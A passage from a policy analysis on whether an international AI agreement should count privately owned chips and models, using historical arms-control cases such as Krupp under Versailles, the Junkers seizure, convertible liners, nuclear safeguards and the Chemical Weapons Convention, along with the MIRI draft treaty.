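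The public figures for Mistral's chips are hard to interpret. Nvidia reports that Mistral's first deployment runs on 18,000 GB200 "systems". Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually use "GB200" to mean a single processor, but it can also mean a unit with two, so the total could be 18,000 or 36,000 processors. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral on about $830 million of bank financing, describes a purchase of 13,800 newer GB300 processors and says Mistral will make some of the site's capacity available to Nvidia. It is unclear whether the GB300s are in addition to the first 18,000 systems.

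### Measurements and guesses

Chip speed is the most certain input because it is published on data sheets. The number of chips is less certain. Epoch AI estimates a site's power capacity largely from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment, and thinks these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. The photographs do not show which chips are inside. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from the equivalent of 97,000 H100s to 53,000, while the power estimate barely changed.

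National totals can be less accurate. Epoch AI's database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79 percent), and there is no complete public list of European AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate would be about a third of the country's total.

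The other inputs depend more on judgement. Britain's steel takeover and the wartime seizures are some guide to legal time. The 40 percent utilization figure is an assumption, which a company could replace with figures from its own training runs. Control time, reassignment time and the reachable share are guesses, because there is no published trial of a data-centre takeover.

The guesses are also likely to be wrong in the same direction, because resistance from the staff and the owner would delay control, leave fewer chips reachable and make the run less efficient. An assessor could therefore work out separate cases for cooperation and resistance, as in this version of the example, where all inputs are again illustrative.

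| | Cooperation | Central case | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal time | 3 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Control time | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Reassignment time | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Reachable share | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Utilization | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| Training time | 100 days | 150 days | 478 days |
| Conversion time | 124 days | 224 days | 718 days |

The result ranges from four months to almost two years with the same chips and the same target. A cautious treaty partner would plan for four months, but the renouncing state could fairly reply that its engineers would never cooperate so readily. More satellite photographs would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how people would behave.

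## How did earlier arms agreements deal with private industry?

Since 1919, states have made arms agreements without knowing how private firms would behave in a crisis. Some agreements forbade firms to make or prepare certain things, some required states to declare plants and admit inspectors, and others limited only the armed forces and left industry out.

| Agreement | Approach | Rule for private industry |
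|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles, 1919 | Prohibition | German firms may make arms only in factories the Allies approve |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Prohibition of preparations | No peacetime preparation of merchant ships for war, apart from stiffened decks |
| League of Nations draft convention, 1930 | Mostly left out | Limits on peacetime forces and spending only |
| Nuclear safeguards, 1972 and 1997 | Declaration and inspection | The same checks on nuclear material whoever owns it |
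| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declaration and inspection, with a ban on weapons | Declarations from plants above set thresholds |

### Versailles and Krupp

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and restricted the factories that could equip a larger one. Under Article 168, firms could make arms only at sites the Allied governments had approved. Every other establishment for the "manufacture, preparation, storage or design" of war material had to close within three months. Germany also had to stop trading in arms, hand over surplus arms-making machinery and give up tanks and poison gas. The stated aim was to make possible a general limitation of every nation's armaments (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses*, 1919). A more immediate reason was that a small army could grow quickly if its suppliers stayed intact.

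These clauses amounted to a territorial renunciation, although the Allies imposed it. They bound Krupp, Germany's principal arms maker, as much as the army. Much of the evidence on Krupp's response comes from company and navy papers that American prosecutors read out at the trial of its directors, recorded in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 10* (1947).

Allied inspectors reached the Krupp works at Essen in May 1920. According to the firm, the Allies' measures destroyed about 10,000 machines and installations and more than 800,000 gauges and special tools. The Allies limited Krupp's gun production to calibres above 17 centimetres and assigned production of smaller guns to a rival, Rheinmetall.

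Gustav Krupp, who ran the firm, concentrated on keeping its skilled staff. "The machines were destroyed, the tools were smashed, but the men remained," he wrote in 1941. The firm put them to work on locomotives, cash registers, milk cans and padlocks. It chose products that kept their metalworking skills in practice, even when those products lost money.

Making civilian goods such as milk cans could not keep Krupp's submarine designers in practice, so the company took their work abroad. In 1920 its shipyard sold submarine blueprints to Japan with the German navy's approval, and its chief submarine designer directed the construction there. In 1922 a dummy company called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS) opened in the Netherlands. According to the navy's secret history, its purpose was to keep a German submarine office together and in constant practice through work for foreign navies.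 Yards in Spain and Finland built submarines to IvS designs, and Turkey bought two.

Krupp worked on guns through the Swedish firm Bofors, giving it licences and steelmaking know-how. In return, Krupp employees could enter the Swedish works at any time and ask for any information. German officers attended firing tests there. The arrangement lasted until 1935, when a new Swedish law barred foreign capital from arms firms. In Germany, Krupp made a gentlemen's agreement with the defence ministry in January 1922 to develop the smaller guns it had no licence to make. In 1925, Krupp and the army opened a secret design office in Berlin under the name Koch and Kienzle.

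Germany announced its rearmament on 16 March 1935. The first new submarine entered service three and a half months later, on 29 June, and by 1 October the navy had twelve submarines with trained crews. Counting from the announcement understates how long the conversion took, because the navy had been collecting parts in secret, the builders had laid down the first boat in February, and IvS had been preparing for about thirteen years.

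Krupp's records conflict on how well the inspections worked. Gustav Krupp boasted in 1941 that he had duped the Allied commissions with his milk cans. The firm's gun designers complained in an internal history that inspectors and informers had made even the slightest deviation impossible. They recalled that the firm had to dismiss a senior official who tried to save one good gun barrel by switching its number. The designers' account of the factory floor is more believable, since they had no reason to flatter the Allies. Inspectors seem to have controlled production at Essen quite well but missed the design work in Berlin and the Netherlands.

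The papers also conflict about who paid to preserve Krupp's skills. In 1940 Krupp told the armed forces that it had done so at its own expense, but it was asking them for higher prices at the time. Joseph Wirth, chancellor in 1921 and 1922, reminded Gustav Krupp in a letter that he had released considerable state funds for this purpose. The Treaty of Versailles was binding law in Germany, as the defence ministry's lawyers accepted in 1927, but the government responsible for enforcing it was secretly helping to pay for its evasion.

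The judges dismissed the charges of planning aggressive war for lack of evidence, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *NMT Case 10*. They convicted eleven of the twelve defendants of plunder, using forced labour or both. The account of the secret design work therefore relies on the firm's and the navy's own documents, and some of the people who wrote them were boasting to a Nazi audience.

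Versailles delayed Germany's return to submarines, leaving it with none in service for more than sixteen years, but the Allies used that time badly. They withdrew their inspectors by early 1927, and Britain signed an agreement accepting a German submarine fleet eleven days before the first new submarine entered service. The public also learned little during the inspections. When asked in March 1925 how many German munitions factories were still operating, a British minister declined to answer until the Allies had studied the latest inspection report (Hansard).

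The AI company in the mid-sized state could copy Krupp's plan by keeping its researchers on permitted projects at home and lending a few to a laboratory abroad. These projects would probably preserve less skill than Krupp's did, so the company would rely more on the staff abroad, whom inspectors at home would not see.

### The takeover of Junkers

Krupp worked closely with the state, but Hugo Junkers, who built all-metal aircraft at Dessau, resisted three successive German regimes. *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany* (Byers, 2002) describes how the state finally removed him. The Versailles restrictions on German aircraft makers had lasted until 1926, and Junkers had moved some work abroad. The Deutsches Museum records branch factories in Sweden and Turkey, and he had another near Moscow.

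In March 1932 Junkers's companies became insolvent. The transport ministry stopped all payments to his aircraft firm while pressing him to give up control. Military planners also wanted his patents for a pool so that other factories could mass-produce his designs under licence.

After Hitler took power in January 1933, officials withheld orders until Junkers handed over the patents. Police arrested three of his associates, including his son-in-law, and restricted his travel because he was a witness in a treason inquiry. He signed the patents over on 2 June. On 17 October police brought him, aged 74, from Bavaria to Dessau to meet a prosecutor and the president of the regional chamber of commerce. They demanded 51 percent of the shares that night and threatened to begin criminal proceedings in the morning. He gave in after six hours.

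Junkers kept his remaining shares and went on fighting. In 1934 Germany's supreme court refused to hear the treason case for lack of evidence. The air ministry then had the aviation law changed so that the state could take over aircraft firms for "reasonable compensation". Junkers died in February 1935, before the two sides agreed on a price. By 1938 the state-owned company employed more than 45,000 people.

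The German state took control without a requisition order. It exploited the firm's debts and need for public contracts, threatened its owner with prosecution, and introduced a suitable law only when he kept resisting.

After Junkers's founder lost control of the company, its engineers designed the Ju 87 and Ju 88 bombers and the first jet engine to enter mass production. The jet-engine firm Power Jets, by contrast, did not go on inventing after its engineers resigned. But the Junkers engineers had several years and a rearming state's money, so their case is weak evidence about what a government could get from a seized AI company within months.

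Historians disagree about how typical the Junkers case was. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that the regime generally respected freedom of contract, even for war-related projects, and let firms choose among several kinds of contract. Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, agrees that the regime preferred inducements to force, but argues that a few spectacular seizures, including Junkers, frightened everyone else. His example is Opel, a German carmaker owned by General Motors. Its American managers agreed in 1939 to make bomber components only to prevent a takeover by Junkers, which the state owned by then.

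Hayes's argument fits what some businessmen said later. In testimony reproduced by the Mazal Library, a Nuremberg witness was asked what happened to firms that refused the state, and his first example was Junkers. He also said that the government had forced Krupp to rearm. That is harder to believe, because Gustav Krupp wrote, in a passage also in the Mazal Library, that he had had "the satisfaction of reporting to the Führer" that his firm stood ready.

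### Merchant ships built for conversion

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. American negotiators reasoned that merchant ships would matter more as navies shrank. Article XIV therefore banned peacetime preparations on merchant ships "for the purpose of converting such ships into vessels-of-war" (text held by the National Library of New Zealand). Owners could still stiffen the decks to carry guns of up to six inches in calibre.

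The article restricted preparations but not the merchant fleets themselves, which suited Britain because it had many fast liners. The US Navy still worried about these liners after further naval talks failed in 1927. Time reported that liners such as the *Mauretania* could become light fighting ships "by the mere mounting of guns".

Converting liners into aircraft carriers was more tempting. Carriers were the only class below the battleship whose total tonnage the treaty limited, according to a report in the National Library of New Zealand. Japan's limit was 81,000 tons. A liner has the long hull a carrier needs, and a shipping company can earn money with it until war comes.

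Japan's navy paid 60 percent of the cost of two fast liners, *Izumo Maru* and *Kashiwara Maru*, according to Weapons and Warfare. The design included double hulls to protect against torpedoes, more powerful engines, space for aircraft fuel and extra cabling, and a superstructure that shipyards could easily adapt for hangars and lifts. The same shipping line owned three slightly smaller liners, the Nitta Maru class, that were also designed for conversion into aircraft carriers, according to Warshipsresearch's *Japanese passenger ship Yawata Maru 1938-1941 and escort carrier Unyo 1942-1944* (2026).

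These liners broke no rule in force, though people often describe them as a way round the Washington limits. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The builders laid down *Yawata Maru* in December 1938. Wikipedia's *Japanese aircraft carrier Jun'yō* gives March 1939 for *Kashiwara Maru*. While the treaty was still in force, Japan had designed some naval support ships for conversion, such as the submarine tender *Taigei*, but Article XIV did not cover them because they were not merchant ships.

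All five liners became carriers. Weapons and Warfare's *Japanese aircraft carrier Kaiyō* records that *Kasuga Maru* joined the fleet in September 1941, before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The naval dockyard at Kure converted *Yawata Maru* in about six months. According to Weapons and Warfare, work on the two larger ships took under eight months from October 1941. But the navy had bought both unfinished hulls in February 1941 and commissioned the second in July 1942, so it took between 15 and 18 months to get from purchase to commissioning.

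The two larger ships were slow for fleet carriers and had no armour, but otherwise compared quite well with purpose-built carriers. The other three, with a top speed of about 21 knots, resembled the small carriers that other navies used to escort convoys. Years of preparation had produced useful ships, but not quickly. British dockyards adapted *Atlantic Conveyor* in about ten days in 1982 because the conversion was much simpler.

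Article XIV lapsed before anyone seriously tested it, so it is hard to say what it achieved. It could not have stopped conversion in wartime, because a state at war could suspend most of the treaty after giving notice (Article XXII, in the text at the National Library of New Zealand). At most, it could make conversion take longer. An AI agreement could likewise forbid preparations such as reserving computing for the army or rehearsing staff transfers. Inspectors would often struggle to tell such preparations from ordinary business, because a company has good commercial reasons to vet its engineers and keep a spare copy of its weights. A Japanese shipowner could similarly have defended a double hull as a safety feature.

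### The League's argument over war potential

In Article 8 of the League of Nations' 1919 Covenant, reproduced in Coordinamento Adriatico's *1919* (1919), members agreed that private arms manufacture was "open to grave objections". They also promised to exchange "full and frank information" about industries that they could adapt to war, but the League had no inspectors to check what governments told it.

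A commission began preparing a general disarmament treaty in 1926, and one of the first questions it faced was what to limit. Governments could try to limit a country's whole capacity to wage war, including its factories, raw materials, railways and population, or only the forces it maintained in peacetime. The French called the broader capacity *potentiel de guerre*, or war potential.

France and several of its allies wanted the treaty to take war potential into account. They pointed out that the side with more steel, chemicals and men had eventually won the First World War. Germany had over 60 million people to France's 40 million, and a larger heavy industry. If both countries had armies of the same size, Germany would be much stronger after a year of fighting. France wanted the treaty to compensate less industrial states with larger standing forces, or with firm promises of help if they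 were attacked, but it did not expect Germany to close its steelworks.

Britain, the United States and Germany preferred to limit peacetime forces rather than war potential. They objected that nobody could say how many tons of coal equalled a trained division. A limit on potential would also interfere with ordinary economic life, and a formula that allowed weaker states extra soldiers would reward governments for exaggerating their weakness. Factories also take time to convert, so they are much less useful than a standing army for a surprise attack.

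Each side wanted to count what its opponent had. Germany opposed counting its industry but wanted the treaty to limit trained reserves and stored weapons, because France had plenty of both and the Treaty of Versailles had deprived Germany of them. France opposed those limits just as firmly.

The commission's military experts concluded that states could not in practice limit a country's ultimate strength in war. The draft convention of December 1930 therefore set limits on troops, warships, military aircraft and spending, and left out most industry. The one exception, in the spirit of Article XIV, was a request that governments not require military features in civil aircraft. The disarmament conference opened in Geneva in 1932. Germany walked out in October 1933, a few days before the police brought Hugo Junkers to Dessau, and the conference never produced a treaty.

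The French were largely right about the danger, since German industry equipped a very large army and air force within about six years after Hitler took power. But France's critics were right that it had no workable way to measure war potential, and a treaty built on an arbitrary formula might have collapsed even sooner.

Two of the objections are weaker for AI. Analysts can express very different chips in H100 equivalents, a far better common unit than the League had for coal and soldiers. Conversion can also be much faster if a company already has a strong model. The objection about ordinary economic life is just as strong, since hospitals, banks and shops use the same data centres.

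### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows civil industry to enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection. The American Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 had proposed the bolder step of putting the most dangerous plants under international ownership. Under the treaty, each non-nuclear state instead accepts checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA published the standard agreement for these checks, INFCIRC/153, in 1972.

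Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere", whoever owns it. A private utility's plutonium is subject to the same checks as a state laboratory's, because a bomb needs the same few kilograms from either source. The state answers to the IAEA, and it must run a national accounting system and make its companies keep the necessary records.

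Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Japan, feared that inspectors would slow their companies or leak trade secrets while American and British firms escaped inspection. INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, therefore restricts routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and requires the IAEA to protect commercial information. The United States and Britain also offered to open their civil plants to inspection, although the treaty did not require it.

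Like auditors, inspectors measure what enters a plant, what leaves and what remains, and investigate if the figures do not balance. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. How soon they need to detect it depends on what the IAEA calls "conversion time", the time it takes to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. This is about seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Inspectors therefore check the materials closest to military use most often, and do not have to determine whether a state intends to build a bomb.

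This system missed a secret enrichment programme that Iraq ran while inspectors were regularly checking the material it had declared. They learned of the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The Additional Protocol of 1997, a further agreement now in force in more than 140 states, requires those states to also declare factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts, even if the factories hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already visiting.

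Ownership does matter in one part of the protocol. A state must declare fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material if it funds, authorises or controls the work. If private firms do such research without state involvement, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only in the most sensitive fields, such as enrichment. The rules are weakest on private know-how, which is a large part of what a government would want from an AI company.

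Accounting for nuclear material cannot detect the theft of knowledge, because designs can be stolen without any uranium going missing. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where he used them to help build its bomb.

The record is otherwise good. No state has publicly been shown to have built a bomb with material diverted from a privately owned plant under full safeguards. The system is only part of the reason, since most of the states that tried to build a bomb used government facilities and had little private nuclear industry. The system also does not reduce latency. Japan has kept its plutonium under these rules for decades, and any member can leave the treaty at three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003.

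### Chemical plants

Negotiators could not apply the nuclear method to chemicals, because too many factories handle substances with military uses. The Versailles ban on poison gas had largely targeted the size and sophistication of Germany's chemical industry, according to chemworldwars' *Disarmament*. But the Allies left most of that industry in place. In 1936 a chemist at the German firm IG Farben discovered the nerve agent tabun while looking for insecticides, and a few years later Germany was making it by the ton.

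The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons outright. Each member must impose the ban on every person and company on its territory. Companies may still make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. The convention lists the most relevant chemicals in three schedules according to their danger and their civilian uses. States declare plants above certain thresholds each year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can inspect the larger ones.

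| Category | Example | Declaration above, per year | Inspection above, per year | Plants open to inspection | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons, few other uses | Sarin | 100 grams for medicine or research | All declared sites | Under 30 | 11 |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, for inks and mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, by chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 | 42 |
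| Schedule 3: large commercial uses | Phosgene, for plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 | 19 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | Over 4,000 | 169 |

These 241 inspections are spread unevenly. At this rate, a Schedule 2 plant would be inspected about every five years and a plant in the last category about every 25. The OPCW added the last category because a factory that makes ordinary pesticides may have equipment that could make nerve agents. The thresholds spare small laboratories and keep the work affordable, but they also let a cheater avoid scrutiny by staying below them.

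Companies get several protections. The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours before inspecting a Schedule 3 plant or one that makes other organic chemicals. It can inspect no more than 20 plants in the last two categories in any one country each year, and fewer in countries with little industry. Managers can cover sensitive equipment if they show in another way that it is harmless. In the United States, inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in.

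Chemical companies helped design the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules and let governments practice inspections in their plants during the negotiations. They had reason to cooperate: the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and the companies didn't want to be known as suppliers of poison gas. American drug companies were less willing to accept similar rules for biology. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect companies' secrets. That treaty bans biological weapons but still has no routine checks on industry.

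Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, in 2023. There is no public record of inspectors finding that a declared commercial plant had made weapons. This may be because the rules deter companies, or because governments that want such weapons prefer to use their own facilities. Syria, which kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, relied on a military programme and on chlorine, which no schedule lists because it has so many uses. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, public or private, but none has done so.

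### Copied models and general-purpose chips

Nuclear accounting relies on material being in only one place at a time, so if 8 kilograms of plutonium leave a store, the store holds 8 kilograms less. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who finds the declared copy in place learns nothing about whether others exist. Watching a company delete its weights also proves less than counting smashed machines at Essen, as the Allies did, or watching members burn their mustard gas, as the OPCW did, because the company may have another copy abroad.

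Chips are more like plutonium. They are physical, a few companies design the best ones, and a chip moved to another building is missing from the first. There are also few enough large sites to inspect regularly. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a body that inspected as often as the OPCW does could visit each of the 100 largest data centres more than twice a year.

Inspectors would find it hard to determine what the chips are used for. A large stock of thiodiglycol has only a few plausible uses, and inspectors can compare it with a factory's orders for ink, whereas the same H100 can be used to train a frontier model and to recommend films on the same day. A data centre is therefore more like the pesticide plants in the convention's last category, which inspectors rarely visit. Rare visits are tolerable there partly because a militarily useful chemical arsenal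 requires tons of material and leaves residues that a laboratory can detect months later. A training run leaves no trace on the chip, so inspectors would need records that the operator cannot easily forge.

Remote use also weakens inspection by location. IvS continued German submarine design from an office on Dutch territory, and an AI team today could use a rented data centre abroad without leaving home. The wording of INFCIRC/153, which extends to activities under a state's control "anywhere", fits this problem better than the Versailles list of approved factories. Under such wording, the renouncing state would be responsible for work that its own agencies directed abroad. It would be much less clear whether the wording covered a private company working abroad on its own account, unless the agreement also defined when a government controls a company.

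## Must an AI agreement count corporate capacity, and in what form?

Negotiators who tried to define when a government controls a company would soon have to decide whether private chips and models should affect a state's obligations at all. An agreement could list them in a register, so that partners know what exists and where, or count them toward a limit on how much the state may have. A register burdens companies far less than a limit, and several of the usual objections to counting are really objections to limits.

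### The case for counting

If an agreement ignored companies, a state could renounce frontier AI in name while keeping the means to build it. The government in the worked example owned 5,000 chips and could gain access to about 60,000 more that were privately owned. An agreement that covered only public property would miss over nine tenths of the computing power available to that government in a crisis. It would also give the government a reason to close its laboratories and move their work to companies.

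If an agreement left companies out, treaty partners' intelligence agencies would still estimate what the state could seize, but without inspectors' figures. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A partner that wrongly expected a seizure to produce a frontier model within weeks might restart its own programme, or even attack. Agreed figures could reassure such a partner, but they could also alert one that had underestimated what a seizure would produce.

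The boundary between companies and governments may also move after the agreement is signed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to become more involved in AI development as AI gains military and economic importance. They see no credible way for today's light regulation to last. Their roughly 400 open questions include how an American national project could absorb other developers, and how long states with different starting points would need to reach a given level of AI. An exemption for private companies could therefore cover much more within a few years.

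### The case against counting

Counting all corporate capacity might discourage the most important states from joining. A limit on all the chips in a country would affect its hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories, and a country with a large AI industry would lose the most by joining. Even strong supporters of an agreement admit that it would have drawbacks. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list the loss of useful AI, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and costs to industry and financial markets.

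Counting every private chip as the state's own also ignores the obstacles to seizure. Owners may lock the machines, researchers may resign and the owner's government may retaliate. A seizure is also hard to hide, so partners would get some warning. These are reasonable objections to counting private chips in full, but weaker objections to counting them at all. Warning helps only if partners have time to respond, and a government that gained control gradually might never need an obvious seizure.

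Corporate capacity is also hard to measure. Inspectors can count chips but cannot determine how many of them a government could use against the owner's wishes. In the worked example, the estimated conversion time ranged from four months to almost two years, depending on guesses about cooperation.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap. AI is a general-purpose capability, they argue, and states compete over the inputs to it, such as chips, factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also expect China to sign and cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They want the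 United States to deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access without any treaty. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing the category-error argument, after a conversation with one of them.)

They are right that a count of chips reveals little about how the chips are used. Their claim that nobody can inspect or limit computing power is less convincing, because their own policy needs much of the same information. They want export controls to cover even "the chips already in the wild", and a government that could enforce such controls would know roughly how many chips other countries have. They do give evidence that enforcement is poor, such as the case in February 2025 when Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such smuggling would make a treaty register less accurate, but it weakens export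 controls at least as much.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a more careful version of the argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and spread throughout the economy. Inspectors would have to look deep inside companies and armed forces, where they might learn secrets that a rival could exploit. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that the leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, perhaps by running it on distinct hardware. Companies might join because governments would pay more for systems that met the standard, or because they feared losing access to markets.

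A cartel of this kind could help partners verify a narrow renunciation in peacetime. It would help much less with a reserve of private capacity, because a company's systems would look civilian until the government took them over, and a government already breaking the agreement could run the army's model on unmarked chips.

### Keeping latency on purpose

Other critics of counting think some latency is good. Ward-Jackson and McBride want European states to be able to build a model quickly if foreign suppliers cut them off. A related argument is that latency discourages cheating. If one party secretly restarted frontier work, others that had kept chips and staff could catch up, so the cheat would gain less. The American writer Jonathan Schell made this argument about nuclear weapons in *The Abolition* (1984), proposing that states could scrap their bombs and deter one another with the ability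 to rebuild them.

A crisis could get worse if every government were able to quickly resume the AI work an agreement had restricted. Each would fear being the last to start, and might seize its companies because it expected others to seize theirs.

An agreement could give states much of the resilience they want without this danger. A country cut off from foreign AI mainly needs to keep running the models it has. Scher and colleagues point out that training a model with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than running one. Data centres with slow cabling could therefore serve hospitals and ministries but would be poor places to train a frontier model. A government that seized one would first have to rewire it. Future training methods might need less bandwidth, so inspectors would have to review the rule on cabling regularly.

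### What the MIRI draft asks of companies

The MIRI draft aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and nearly every other state would eventually join. Each party would have to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from training a model with more than 10^24 operations, about a three-hundredth of the run in the worked example. Runs above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This is a territorial renunciation that covers private companies and government bodies alike.

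The rules for chips also apply regardless of who owns them. Any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Each state would submit a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely.

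The draft counts almost everything and limits what people may do with the chips, but it sets no limit on a country's total. The closest it comes to a cap is a power to restrict the world's annual chip production, so that no party can stockpile chips for a breakout, a rush to build the forbidden AI before others can intervene. Scher and colleagues also propose that officials interview researchers and track where they work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development.

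Under these rules, a seizure alone would change little, because a ministry that took over a data centre would face the same inspectors and training limit as the company had. Partners would need to worry once the state also expelled the inspectors or ignored the limit. A narrow renunciation is much more exposed to seizure, because a company could lawfully have a finished frontier model, which the government could then take.

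The MIRI draft still leaves its members with considerable latent capability. By its own figures, 100,000 H100s could reach the forbidden 10^24 operations in under three hours. At the same speed, they would finish the run in the worked example in about 36 days. Scher and colleagues considered an agreement that scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, which they think could lengthen a breakout to a decade or more. They kept the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and because they were optimistic that inspection and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. The draft also lets companies keep models trained before the agreement, though it limits further training of them, so a government that seized a company would get those models at once.

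No article of the draft forbids a state from requisitioning its own companies' chips. The commentary even suggests that the United States could use its constitutional power to take private property, with compensation, to bring chips into monitored facilities. A government that had done so would have a tested legal procedure and a complete list of the chips' locations. If it then broke the agreement, the draft would allow the other parties, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or destroy the chips.

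A mid-sized state with one AI company would have its own reasons to hesitate. The draft makes the United States and China the first members of the governing council and gives each a veto. The company would need permission for medium-sized training runs from inspectors whose countries are home to its largest competitors. The draft requires inspectors to protect commercial secrets, but the company would have to show them all its training code and data.

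### A proposal built on chip imports

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes leaving more of the work to national governments. Each would require its companies to report planned frontier training runs and large data centres. An international agency would check whether the national rules met a common standard, and only states that passed could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that this is practical because it involves very few companies. Frontier rules could focus on five to ten companies, and many steps in the chip supply chain have only 1 to 3 suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for the nuclear goods that exporting states control.

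Belfield's main threshold is 10^26 operations, a hundred times higher than MIRI's limit, and crossing it brings closer scrutiny instead of a ban. The plan is meant to make frontier AI safe and secure, so it does not measure what a state could seize. It suggests a penalty for seizure, since a state that took over its companies to escape the rules could lose its supply of new chips. That would hurt a government planning for the next decade much more than one expecting to fight within months, because a state's existing chips would keep working.

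### Four ways to treat the same state

Suppose the mid-sized state has 105,000 chips on its territory. The government owns 5,000, its domestic AI company owns 40,000, and an American cloud company owns 60,000, of which the government rents 5,000. After three months of effort, the government could use 90 percent of the domestic company's chips and 40 percent of the American company's. That would give it 60,000 private chips, as in the central case of the worked example, and 65,000 including its own. Suppose the agreement allows each state of this size 50,000 chips. All these numbers are illustrative.

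| What the agreement counts | Chips counted at first | What the state must do | Chips it could still use after a seizure | Training time for the example's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capacity on the territory | 105,000 | Remove 55,000 | 43,000 | 209 days |
| Only the reachable share | 65,000 | Put 15,000 out of reach | 50,000 | 179 days |
| Only what the state owns or contracts for | 10,000 | Nothing | 65,000 | 138 days |
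| Only the state's own chips, if companies accept declaration, inspection and limits | 5,000 | Admit inspectors to the companies | 65,000 | 138 days |

The training times leave out preparation, which took 74 days in the example.

Counting every chip on a country's territory is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors only have to find the chips. It is also inefficient, because a government that wanted to keep as much capacity as it could for a crisis would first remove American-owned chips, which it would struggle to seize anyway. That would cut the country's computing power by more than half but reduce what the government could use in a crisis by only about a third. The rule would also treat Norway, with its foreign-owned data centres, as a major AI power, and it would miss chips that the domestic company rents abroad.

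Counting the reachable share comes closest to measuring what partners fear, and it rewards a government for making seizure harder. If the domestic company sold 30,000 of its chips to the American one, which could lock them, the state would meet the limit without switching anything off. But nobody can observe the reachable share before a seizure. If the government could reach only 30 percent of the private chips, its count would be 35,000 and it would already comply. At 80 percent, its count would be 85,000. Every government would argue for a low figure for itself and a high one for others, much as the League of Nations' members did over war potential. States whose courts protect companies would also be allowed more chips than states whose companies usually obey officials, and China seems very unlikely to accept such a formula.

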